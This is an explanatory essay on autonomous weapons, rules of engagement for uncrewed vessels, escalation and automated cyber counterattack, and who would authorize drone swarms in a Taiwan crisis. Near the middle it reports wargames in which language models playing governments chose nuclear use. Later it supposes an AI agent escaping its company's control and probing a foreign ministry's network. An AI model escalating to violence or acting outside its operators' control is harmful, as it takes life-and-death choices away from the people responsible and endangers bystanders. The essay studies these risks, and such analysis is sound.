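Corn's example is Michael Behenna, an army lieutenant who took a detainee into the Iraqi desert, interrogated him at gunpoint without authorization, and shot him dead. Behenna claimed the man had thrown concrete at him and reached for his pistol. A court-martial convicted him, and an appeals court held that he had lost the right to self-defence by starting the assault. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, arguing that no one in a combat zone should automatically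 forfeit that right. Corn replies that soldiers use force as agents of the state, so they have only the authority the state has given them.

Corn leaves aside commanders authorized to defend the nation itself. But if, as his reasoning about warships suggests, an attack on a ship is an attack on the nation, then a captain who fires back is both protecting the crew and acting for a government that has not yet decided whether to use force.

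The armed forces still have good reasons for a broad rule. The Stark's crew lost 37 people by waiting, and a soldier who must be certain that a driver is a suicide bomber before firing will often find out too late. A British soldier told Gaston that narrow rules meant more soldiers "going home in bodybags". Narrow rules can also leave civilians unprotected. In the Central African Republic, according to a human rights investigator, armed gangs threw pieces of their victims' flesh at French troops because they knew the rules would stop the troops from responding.

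Recent American policy gives commanders broader authority, at least against drones. Breaking Defense's *Land Warfare* (2026) reports new guidance for military bases in the United States that treats unauthorized surveillance of a designated site as a threat. The guidance also lets commanders act against drones beyond the fence line, which used to be the limit.

### The narrower European approach

Most European states base a soldier's right of self-defence on domestic law and interpret it narrowly, according to Gaston. To act against less direct threats, their soldiers need further permission in their mission's rules of engagement. In Afghanistan, this permission was often unavailable for policy or tactical reasons. Many European soldiers were even more cautious because they feared prosecution at home.

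The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written by a team from the British, Canadian, Australian and American forces, sets out model rules that any country can use. It notes that some states link hostile intent to the mission rather than to self-defence, and that some let superiors limit a unit's right to defend itself. Under the model rules, troops may use force in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. Commanders have no powers beyond individual and unit self-defence unless the rules grant them, which reverses the American presumption. Only the highest levels of government may decide to invoke national self-defence, whereas the American rules let unit commanders exercise it in some circumstances.

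Under the European arrangement, force against hostile intent requires a separate permission, which ministers can grant for one mission and refuse for the next. This separation can help a government avoid fighting it did not choose, even if it finds the European rules too strict. Engineers could build the same separation into an uncrewed vessel, so that it responds to an actual attack but responds to a suspected one only if someone has switched that function on.

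### When hostile intent becomes a number

American rules deliberately leave hostile intent to the commander's judgement. The maritime section gives examples of threatening behaviour but states that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". Commanders must also consider intelligence and the political situation.

A captain now decides on the spot whether to fire at an approaching craft. Engineers cannot program a vessel to use its best judgement, so people would have to make that decision beforehand. With fixed rules, engineers would have to list the conditions for firing, such as a boat coming within 500 yards at more than 30 knots after two warnings. With a learned model, the software would score each approach, and somebody would have to choose the score at which the vessel fires.

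The choice of threshold also determines how many harmless people the vessel will fire at. Here is an invented example. Suppose that one approach in 10,000 is hostile, and that the system detects 99 percent of hostile approaches and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. Out of a million approaches, 100 are hostile and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

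(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.019,

or about 2 percent. A vessel that met 20 boats a day would raise a false alarm every ten days or so, and would meet a real attacker about once in 16 months. If it fired at every alarm, it would shoot at some 50 harmless boats for each hostile one. Yet its makers could truthfully report that it classifies more than 99 percent of approaches correctly, and an officer who heard this might suppose that its alarms were nearly always right.

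The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one approach in 100 were hostile, as might happen in a crisis, about two-thirds of the same system's alarms would be real. Captains adjust for such changes, though not always well. The Stark's captain underestimated the chance of an attack, and the Vincennes's captain overestimated it. Somebody has to change a fixed threshold, which on a vessel at sea requires a working radio link.

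Better equipment, such as a second sensor, would help. Suppose the second sensor had the same error rates as the first, and the vessel fired only if both raised an alarm. If their errors were independent, about 80 percent of the joint alarms would be real, and the vessel would miss 2 percent of attackers instead of 1. But such errors are rarely independent. A fishing skipper who races towards the vessel to save his nets looks dangerous both on radar and on camera. A warning would clear up some of these cases, but innocent crews don't always answer warnings, and the crew of Flight 655 did not.

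This arithmetic applies to people too, and a nervous gunner with the same error rates would do just as badly. But a navy can replace one gunner, whereas it might install the same wrong threshold on every vessel in the fleet before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Does an uncrewed vessel have a self to defend?

An attack on an uncrewed American vessel could well be a hostile act under the written definition, which covers force against designated property and force that hinders a mission. The Department of Defense rules on recovering government property at sea are more explicit. If foreign forces use force to disrupt the recovery of assets vital to national security, American forces must treat this as a hostile act and respond proportionately. The rules therefore already provide for using force to protect an object. But the right of unit self-defence belongs to a unit commander, and the officer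 in charge of an uncrewed vessel may be ashore and in no danger.

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence and its maritime regulator were still working out the more basic questions of how to regulate and classify uncrewed surface vessels, according to *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026).

Corn sees soldiers as agents of the state, with no private right of self-preservation that overrides orders. On that view, a machine has no such right either. It may fire only as far as the state has authorized it to, and the state may choose not to authorize it at all. Corn also assumes that an attack on a warship is an attack on the nation. It is not obvious that the same is true of a small uncrewed boat, since a fishing crew with a net might be able to disable one.

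How certain a navy should be before letting the vessel fire also depends on how much would be lost if the vessel were attacked. If p is the probability that an approach is hostile, L the harm from holding fire against a real attacker, and C the harm from firing at someone harmless, then the expected harm is pL from holding fire and (1 − p)C from firing. Firing is the better choice only if p is greater than C / (C + L).

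On a frigate with 200 people aboard, L is very large, so a captain may reasonably fire while in some doubt. On an uncrewed vessel, L is mostly the value of the hull and its equipment. If a government considers the wrongful killing of a foreign crew 100 times worse than the loss of the vessel, it should want at least 99 percent certainty before the vessel fires, and an alarm in the invented example gives only 2 percent.

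Unlike the Stark, an uncrewed vessel on its own can usually wait for the first shot, because no crew would die if it sank and its government could then decide what to do next. However, rivals who knew that the vessel would never fire first could jam it, board it or tow it away with little risk, and might obtain its sensors and codes. Designers could have it flee, call for help and erase its data, but a navy that kept losing vessels this way would come under pressure to let them fire first.

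The case for waiting is weaker when the vessel is escorting a crewed ship. Unit self-defence extends to other US forces nearby, and L then includes the sailors on that ship. A navy could let the escort fire early at incoming missiles, which have nobody aboard, but still require a person's approval before it fires at a boat or aircraft with people aboard.

Designers would also have to decide what counts as a first shot. The hypothetical vessel at the reef would not have fired at the cutter if its software had required a hit rather than the sound of gunfire.

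## How could automated responses turn an incident into a war?

A single wrongful shot becomes a war only if the other side shoots back, the fighting spreads beyond the people who were there, and both governments continue it once they hear about it. Automation makes the first two steps easier. Its effect on the third is less clear, because presidents and ministers can still refuse to continue.

### From a stumble to a crisis

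The border scenario that Deeks discusses starts with an ambiguous event: an Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. A Russian robot automatically returns fire, an Estonian robot fires too, and a dozen soldiers are dead or injured before anyone in Tallinn or Moscow is likely to know that the patrols have met.

The robots fire before anyone can look to see where a shot came from. Without them, the two patrols might still have ended up shooting at each other, but a person who hears a shot usually looks first, and the sight of a soldier sprawled in the snow would suggest that the shot was an accident.

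Both governments would then have poor evidence. The Russian robot's log would record gunfire from the Estonian side, followed by the robot's return fire. The Estonian log would record a Russian weapon firing a burst into a group of soldiers. Both logs would be accurate, and each government could honestly tell its public that the other side had started it. An apology might not settle the dispute. In the policy advice that Erskine collected for the Australian government, Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. She cites no experiment for this judgement, but it is plausible. Anyone can understand how a man might trip, but a government can accept that a classifier made a mistake only if it believes the other side's engineers.

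In this scenario, the fighting stops at the border because the robots can only shoot what is in front of them. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes how it could spread further. Most automatic defences today are fixed in place and only fend off an incoming threat. Machine learning could support systems that draw on the resources of an entire armed force and launch counter-attacks, and armed forces could link several such systems together. If the Russian robot's report of an attack went straight to an artillery battery that had its own permission to return fire, a stumble could lead to the shelling of an Estonian barracks.

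People who supervise such weapons from a distance may not notice the mistake in time. Remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link is working, according to Breaking Defense's (2024) account of a wargame in which China and the United States both sent large uncrewed forces into the South China Sea. If the link is down, leaders may also have trouble stopping the fighting after they have agreed to stop it. Leys calls this kind of problem the "Battle of New Orleans" problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. British and American troops fought that battle in January 1815, two weeks after their diplomats had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not reached them.

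### The flash-crash comparison

Writers often call this sequence a "flash war", after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes and then regained most of it. According to the regulators' inquiry, a fund was selling a large number of futures contracts in a nervous market, using a program that set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Every program worked as its owners had designed it, but high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

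*Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks, 2020) quotes a United Nations report that applies the lesson to conflict. According to the report, even algorithms with very little autonomy may interact in unforeseen ways before a person has time to intervene. The comparison is sound on this point, because a navy can test its own vessel thoroughly and still not know how it will behave opposite a rival's vessel, which the rival will not make available for testing. The nearest substitute is for allies to test their systems against each other's as if they were adversaries, which Deeks recommends to Australia.

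The comparison does not extend to how the crash ended. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and buyers returned, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. This was possible because every trader had to obey a common authority and the losses could be reversed in a ledger. No such authority can pause both sides of a naval confrontation, and deaths cannot be reversed. Two states could agree that their vessels would all withdraw after any exchange of fire, but each would have to trust the other's vessels to comply.

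In another respect, the comparison exaggerates the danger. The trading programs were all connected to the same markets, so a fall in price reached them all almost at once. Patrol vessels are miles apart and have limited ammunition and range. Unless they are networked, a fight between two vessels may well end when one sinks. The literature may also be lopsided. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on AI and the future of war concentrates on risks and ethics and neglects the bargaining advantages that AI might give a state.

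### How rare errors add up

Suppose that a fleet of uncrewed vessels has 50 encounters a day with foreign ships, and that in one encounter out of 10,000 it wrongly opens fire. These numbers are invented, and the error rate is 50 times better than the rate of false alarms in the earlier example of a vessel that judges hostile intent. In a year the fleet has 18,250 encounters. The chance of at least one wrongful engagement is

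1 − (1 − 0.0001)^18,250 ≈ 0.84,

or 84 percent, and the average is nearly two a year. To bring the chance down to 1 percent a year, engineers would have to reduce the error rate to about one in 1.8 million. To show by testing alone that they had succeeded, with the usual 95 percent confidence, they would need more than five million realistic encounters without a single mistake.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one encounter makes a mistake in the next no more likely. This is doubtful for vessels that run the same software in the same waters. Suppose the software fails only under one rare condition, such as a certain kind of radar interference, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes the fleet fire wrongly in a tenth of that day's encounters. The average error rate is still one in 10,000, but the chance of any wrongful engagement in a year falls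 to about 30 percent, because most years have no such day. When such a day comes, the fleet fires on about five foreign ships within hours. A government whose ships came under fire in five places on one day would find it hard to believe that it was an accident.

A wrongful engagement does not necessarily lead to war. Suppose again that errors are independent, that one wrongful engagement in ten sets off an automatic reply, and that governments fail to contain one in 20 of the resulting exchanges. The fleet would then cause a war about once in 110 years. If governments failed half the time, it would cause one about every 11 years. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows how much the risk of war depends on what leaders do after the first exchange. Researchers have tried to study those decisions with wargames.

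### What happens in the wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory 2020 study by the American research organisation RAND, drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. During the simulated conflict, players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation.

A threat to retaliate is more believable if the response will be automatic, because the other side can no longer hope that the defender will lose his nerve. But automating the response also removes the defender's chance to hold back after a mistake. The study found that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, especially signals of de-escalation, and that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A single game can show that unintended escalation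 is possible and suggest how it might happen, but it cannot establish how often it would.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran and compared several games. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior American commander. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia was in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, a fictional American ally, and had used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. The only difference between the games was that four teams were told the aircraft was a Predator drone, while three were told it was a crewed MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

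None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force, or fighter escorts for later flights, and some of them joked about sending Katunia a bill. One team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator". All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even these teams tried to limit the damage, for instance by targeting a single missile site or hangars where few people were likely to be.

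Seven games are too few for statistical analysis, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, which suggests that deaths do not explain the whole difference. The officers and players were all American, and the games had no live opponent who could respond. Lin-Greenberg says that wargames cannot predict a real crisis, and that low stakes may make players bolder than they would be in one.

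The games are also limited as evidence about autonomous weapons because the machine in them was attacked, whereas in the border scenario and the earlier example of the vessel at the reef, the machine kills people. A government that has lost four sailors to an uncrewed vessel is closer to the position of the teams that lost a crew, all of which wanted to strike. But Katunia fired its missile deliberately. A government might be more patient if it believed that software had made a mistake, though the games do not test this.

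The scenario in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) is closer to the reef incident. Researchers put 107 national security experts into a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an American weapon with AI, set to fire automatically, misfires and kills Chinese personnel. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, played the same game. Their choices broadly agreed with those of the experts but differed significantly on particular actions, and the researchers urged caution about giving such models autonomy or following their strategic advice. Because the experts played the American side, the game is more informative about how the state that made the mistake would behave than about how the victim would.

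Other researchers have let language models play whole governments. In Kenneth Payne's simulations, the models used tactical nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then ran their own game, in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute. In the first version, the models avoided war, apart from some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war. In the third, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

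League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson admit that three set-ups with a few runs each cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting the models write any move they liked rather than choose from a menu.

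These results tell us little about the weapons on a patrol vessel, because a program that classifies radar tracks doesn't weigh national strategy as a language model does when it plays a president in a game. The results would matter more if an armed force let a language model decide how a whole fleet should respond to an attack, and the model's instructions might then deserve as much scrutiny as the model. League and Dawson also warn that every copy of a model has the same biases, so a thousand runs can measure the model precisely without showing whether it is wrong. If a fleet used one model throughout, these shared biases would be another reason to doubt that errors are independent.

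### Reasons to expect restraint

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Relations were already bad because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran the year before. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not grow into a wider war because the aircraft was a drone, and starting a war over lost equipment is different from starting one over a death. Trump gave the same reason, saying "We had nobody in the drone" and that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard.

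Trump wrote the next day, however, that he had stopped an air strike only ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought this out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The case supports both sides of the argument. The absence of a crew made restraint easier, but restraint also depended on a person having time to ask how many would die, and an automatic response would have left no time for that.

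Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits the same pattern. According to Lin-Greenberg, Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria but did not attack Turkey.

Governments have held back even after losing people. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. This is perhaps the nearest historical equivalent to a weapon that starts shooting on its own, because the leaders who would have had to answer for the attack had not decided to launch it. President Kennedy did not retaliate, although he said he would destroy the missile sites if there were more attacks. In 1969, after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people,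 the United States mobilised a large force but did not use it.

These cases are the best argument against the idea that an automatic exchange leads straight to war. Leaders can treat the first deaths as an accident, or decide that a war would be worse. But they need to be in control of their forces when they make that choice. Kennedy could wait for a second attack because American weapons had not already fired back after the first. If they had, Soviet soldiers would have died as well as an American pilot, and Soviet leaders would also have had to consider public anger or loss of face.

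In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (2022), Nathan Wood goes further and argues that autonomous weapons can help to keep the peace. He says they only add to a state's political and military options, and that some of the new options are alternatives to war. A government that wants to show it will defend a reef could send an uncrewed vessel, and a rival could sink it without killing anyone. This is a fair point if the vessel loses the fight, but it is weaker if the vessel may win, because then people on the other side would die.

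Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, finds that drones make clashes more frequent but each clash less likely to grow. At an event reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he called the increase in clashes a moral hazard, because leaders who risk none of their own people start confrontations more readily. In a separate wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation. The overall risk of war depends on which effect is stronger. If drones made clashes three times as common and each clash half as likely to turn into a war, the total risk would rise by half. Repeated losses might also eventually exhaust a government's patience, especially if it had only a few drones.

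### Automatic cyber counterattack

Cyber operations resemble the flash crash more closely than anything at sea does, because both sides' programs are connected to the same network and act within fractions of a second. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and works on cyber defence, reportedly developed or tried to develop a system that would counterattack automatically. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed in 2014 that it was called MonsterMind. As Deeks describes it, algorithms would constantly search metadata, the records of where internet traffic comes from and goes, for malicious patterns. They would stop an attack and then launch a retaliatory one without a person's approval. It is not publicly known whether the system ever worked this way.

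An automated system that strikes back can do more harm than one that only blocks attacks. Deeks mentions another American tool, Tutelage, which inspects three million packets of data a second on an unclassified Defense Department system to prevent attacks. If it blocks harmless traffic by mistake, somebody loses an email or a connection. A counterattack reaches into someone else's computers, possibly in another country. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, accepted that the United States might need automated cyber counterattacks, but he worried that one could accidentally crash an aircraft.

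Cyberattackers commonly route their operations through hijacked machines in other countries, such as a hospital's server or thousands of infected home computers. A program that strikes back at the apparent source then hits a bystander, whose government may respond in kind. Human analysts also misidentify attackers, but they can spend days checking the technical evidence against other intelligence.

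An attacker might even provoke a mistaken response on purpose. Deeks and colleagues imagine a state that knows its victim has automatic defences and launches its attack from the power grid or other critical infrastructure of a third country, so that the victim's automatic reply damages that infrastructure and the third country has to react. The attacker could also use forged recordings and fake communications to make the third country look guilty. Two of its rivals would then be fighting each other without knowing why. False-flag operations used to require deceiving a person, but here the attacker only has to find inputs that make a program respond. If the program always responds in the same way, an attacker who succeeds once knows how to do it again.

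Some scholars think people exaggerate the danger of escalation in cyberspace. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan point out that there has been little of it so far. One reason may be that a state that wants to retaliate often lacks the right tools, or does not know of a suitable weakness in its rival's systems, when it needs to act. Very few known cyber operations have done enough damage to count as a use of force under the UN Charter. Deeks accepts that these restraints have worked but doubts they will last. A highly autonomous program might find its own way into a rival's systems, so a shortage of prepared tools would no longer slow retaliation. A government would also find it harder to signal its intentions during an operation it had not planned, possibly against an opponent it had not identified. Both of Deeks's arguments are about future systems, whereas the record of restraint comes from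 operations in which people made most of the decisions.

An intrusion that no government ordered could also trigger an automatic counterattack. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and the agent probed a foreign ministry's network. If the ministry had an automatic counterattack system, that system might attack the company's computers, even though the US government knew nothing about the probe. American officials would then see a foreign government attacking an American company, and might learn only later what had provoked the attack.

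Deeks and colleagues recommend safeguards such as limits on what an algorithm may do and an alarm that calls a person when certain conditions arise. For cyber defence, the natural limit is the edge of the defender's own network. Software could block traffic, disconnect machines and repair them at full speed, but a person would have to approve anything that went further. This would sometimes let an attacker escape or strike again from the same computers. A government could reasonably accept that drawback in peacetime, since cutting off an attack usually matters more than punishing it immediately. The case for automatic counterattack is strongest when blocking fails and the attack is causing serious physical damage, but that is also when a wrong guess about who is behind it is most dangerous.

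## Who would decide when drone swarms fight for Taiwan?

The patrol vessel at the reef is invented, but American commanders have a real plan to send thousands of uncrewed weapons into contested water. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, and has never ruled out taking it by force. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the new head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told a Washington Post columnist that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the United States would fill the strait with uncrewed submarines, surface ships and aerial drones as soon as a Chinese invasion fleet began to cross. Paparo said he could make the invaders' lives miserable "for a month", giving American, Taiwanese and partner forces time to assemble a full response.

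Paparo said the weapons were classified, so the public does not know how many would choose their own targets and how many would be steered by a person. The public also does not know who would switch them on.

### From Replicator to a new command

Many of the drones were supposed to come from Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline the armed forces had received only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025). Officials who spoke to MeriTalk also put deliveries in the hundreds, but said thousands more were on contract. Some members of Congress complained that they struggled to find out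 what the programme was buying.

Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the software often failed in exercises to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications, as China probably would.

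In 2025 the Pentagon gave the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. DAWG began with $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, more than it requested for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put DAWG and several other drone offices under a single manager, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. Two weeks later an official said that a new task force in Special Operations Command was absorbing DAWG, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

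Drone deliveries picked up in 2026, but many went to the command that covers the Middle East. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines for that command. The Indo-Pacific is due to receive some later. Brest (2026), in *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*, reports that the Pentagon has also ordered 90,000 small drones in two rounds, at about $5,000 each, and had most of the first 30,000 by late October. He quotes an official who says the armed forces need hundreds of thousands just for training. These totals are a poor measure of readiness for Taiwan, because the strait is about 180 km wide and many small drones cannot fly that far.

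In early December 2026 the new command existed only as a plan. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that calls for a nominee to lead the command by 7 January and a first operating capability by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating such a command takes an act of Congress. If Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The authorities under discussion concern buying equipment and managing forces, so the memo does not change who may open fire.

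Congress may well refuse to support AUTOWARCOM. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee has doubts about the command. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). DAWG's money is in a separate spending package, according to The Cipher Brief, and by late November Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the $350 billion package was likely to fail.

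### Why the plan favours early decisions

Paparo believes China wants "a short, sharp war" that ends before other countries can react (The Washington Times, 2024). A fleet moving at 15 knots would need about six and a half hours to cross 180 km. For the swarm to catch the fleet on the way, someone must give the order within the first few hours.

Most of the weapons would also already have to be nearby. Guam, the closest large American base on US soil, is about 2,800 km from Taiwan, so an uncrewed boat at 20 knots would take three days to reach Taiwan from there. From Okinawa in southern Japan, it would take about 17 hours. Aircraft could bring some systems faster, but if a government waited for the Chinese fleet to sail before moving its boats, most of them would arrive after the landing.

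Jamming makes an early decision even more attractive. Suppose an uncrewed boat is waiting in the strait when its radio link fails. If the boat needs the link to fire, China can stop it from firing by jamming the link. Letting it fire without the link means that someone must give permission beforehand, knowing less about what is happening. Designers can narrow that permission, for instance to large landing ships inside a marked area during the next 12 hours. The boat would then be useful against an invasion and fairly safe at other times, but someone would still have to start the 12-hour period before the link failed.

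### Taiwan's government and the host governments

Taiwan would decide when its own drones fight. It has pledged to buy almost 50,000 over three years and to make 180,000 a year by 2028, but *The Arsenal of Autonomy* (Hanacek and Richards) puts its actual output at 8,000 to 10,000. Taiwan's constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and requires the legislature to approve a declaration of war, but neither has to act before the first shot. In 2022 the defence minister told lawmakers that Taiwan would treat a Chinese aircraft or drone entering its airspace as a first strike. Previously, China would have had to fire something. In December 2025 the ministry said that if China attacked suddenly, units would carry out their missions without waiting for orders. Taiwanese policy therefore already gives units authority to act in advance of an attack order, though the public statements concern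 people and do not specify what software may do.

A Taiwanese shot could draw in the United States without any decision by the American president, because the two countries use some of the same equipment. In 2024 Washington approved the sale to Taiwan of drones from the Altius family, which the Pentagon's Replicator program was also buying. The American company Kratos and Taiwan's military research institute have also tested a joint attack drone, according to a Reuters report that Meta.mk carried in Macedonian. A Chinese captain whose ship is hit by such a drone may be unable to tell which government launched it.

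Japan and the Philippines can refuse to let American forces use their territory. Under diplomatic notes exchanged in 1960, the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese bases, unless it is defending Japan. Japan's forces may fight for another country only if an attack on that country threatens Japan's survival, and the government normally needs parliament's approval first. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in November 2025 that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could meet this test. The Philippines lets American forces use nine of its bases, some in the north, facing Taiwan. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in 2023 that the bases were not for offensive action.

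These governments have the most influence before the weapons leave port. Once an uncrewed boat has sailed from Okinawa, Japan can protest but cannot recall it. Before agreeing to store the boats, a prudent host would therefore ask about their settings, including what the boats may do without a communications link.

Australia and Britain might also contribute vessels. According to *AUKUS and War Powers* (Skeffington and Laderman, 2024), both governments can legally commit forces without a vote in parliament, although British governments normally seek one before a large offensive operation.

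### The president and Congress

No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan. A 1954 mutual defence treaty lapsed in 1980, after President Carter recognised the government in Beijing. Even that treaty left each side to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". *The Taiwan Relations Act*, a history of the law that followed the treaty, suggests that many members of Congress were surprised to learn that the commitment had never been automatic.

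The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 uses the same formula. Section 3(c), as published in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the president to promptly inform Congress of any threat to Taiwan's security or its social or economic system, and of any resulting danger to American interests. Then "the President and the Congress shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes, appropriate action". The Act therefore gives both branches a part in the choice, without promising that the United States will fight or permitting the president to start a war. An executive order on Justia delegates some of the president's other duties under the Act to officials but reserves those in section 3 to the president. A later president could revise that order.

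Congress probably could not take part during a crossing of six and a half hours. It took three days to authorize force after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that was very fast. The War Powers Resolution's limit of 60 to 90 days would not help much either. Ravert (2026) observes in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* that a great deal can happen in 90 days when forces use drones. Paparo's hellscape is supposed to last one month, so it could be over before the 60-day mark.

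The president's authority to act without Congress depends on whom China attacks. Skeffington and Laderman report wide agreement that a president may respond to an attack on American territory or forces. If China opened an invasion by bombing the American bases on Okinawa and Guam, few in Washington would question the president's right to fire back. Lawyers disagree about whether he could enter the war without Congress if China avoided American forces. Skeffington and Laderman expect future presidents to interpret ambivalence in Congress as support.

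Congress could authorize the president in advance to defend Taiwan, as it did in January 1955. China was then shelling islands that Taiwan held, and Congress authorized President Eisenhower to use the armed forces as he thought necessary to protect Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores against armed attack. Congress repealed this authorization, known as the Formosa Resolution, in 1974. Republicans introduced a Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act in 2020 and again in 2021, but neither version passed. It would have authorized force against a direct Chinese attack on Taiwan's forces, against the seizure of territory that Taiwan governs, and in cases where people in Taiwan had been killed or were in imminent danger of being killed.

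Supporters want China to know before it attacks that no vote in Congress could delay the American response. Opponents can reply that such a law lets one person start a war with a nuclear power based on a vote Congress took years earlier, under different circumstances. The bill's conditions are also uneven. An invasion plainly meets the first two, but a blockade in which nobody fires may meet none, while the death of one fisherman in a collision might arguably meet the third.

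### The regional commander and the unit commander

Only the president or the secretary of defense can authorize collective self-defence. The regional commander therefore could not launch the swarm on his own authority merely to protect Taiwan, although Paparo's description could suggest that he would do so when he sees the fleet move. The commander can plan, ask for permission, and move forces within the limits of his orders.

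However, those movements can affect who makes the later decision. An invasion fleet sailing towards Taiwan does not necessarily threaten any American unit. But if the commander has already placed 200 uncrewed boats in its path, the Chinese will probably shoot at them or push them aside. Commanders could treat that as a hostile act and fire back. American weapons might then be fighting the Chinese navy before the president had decided whether to defend Taiwan.

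Unit commanders have the narrowest legal authority but may be the last people able to act. A destroyer captain could hold fire even where unit self-defence would allow a shot, but an officer supervising 50 boats from a control room ashore can do so only while the communication links work.

### From warning to first shot in three cases

The timings in the table below are invented for illustration, but they fit the distances. Each cell ends with the people who could still say no.

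| Step | Invasion | Blockade | Coast-guard incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Weeks before, as ships and supplies gather. President, Congress, Taiwan, host governments | A few days or none, if an exercise turns into a blockade. President, Taiwan, host governments | None, since patrols are routine. Whoever approved the patrol |
| Moving systems forward | Three days to two weeks before. President, regional commander, host governments | During the first week. President, regional commander, host governments | A month before. Fleet commander, host governments |
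| Activation | As the fleet sails. President or secretary of defense | Weeks later, before a convoy sets out. President or secretary of defense | On the morning of the patrol. An officer ashore |
| First engagement | One to six hours after activation. Operators whose links work | When a ship near the convoy seems to attack. Operators, if they have time | Seconds after an apparent shot. Nobody, if the link is down |

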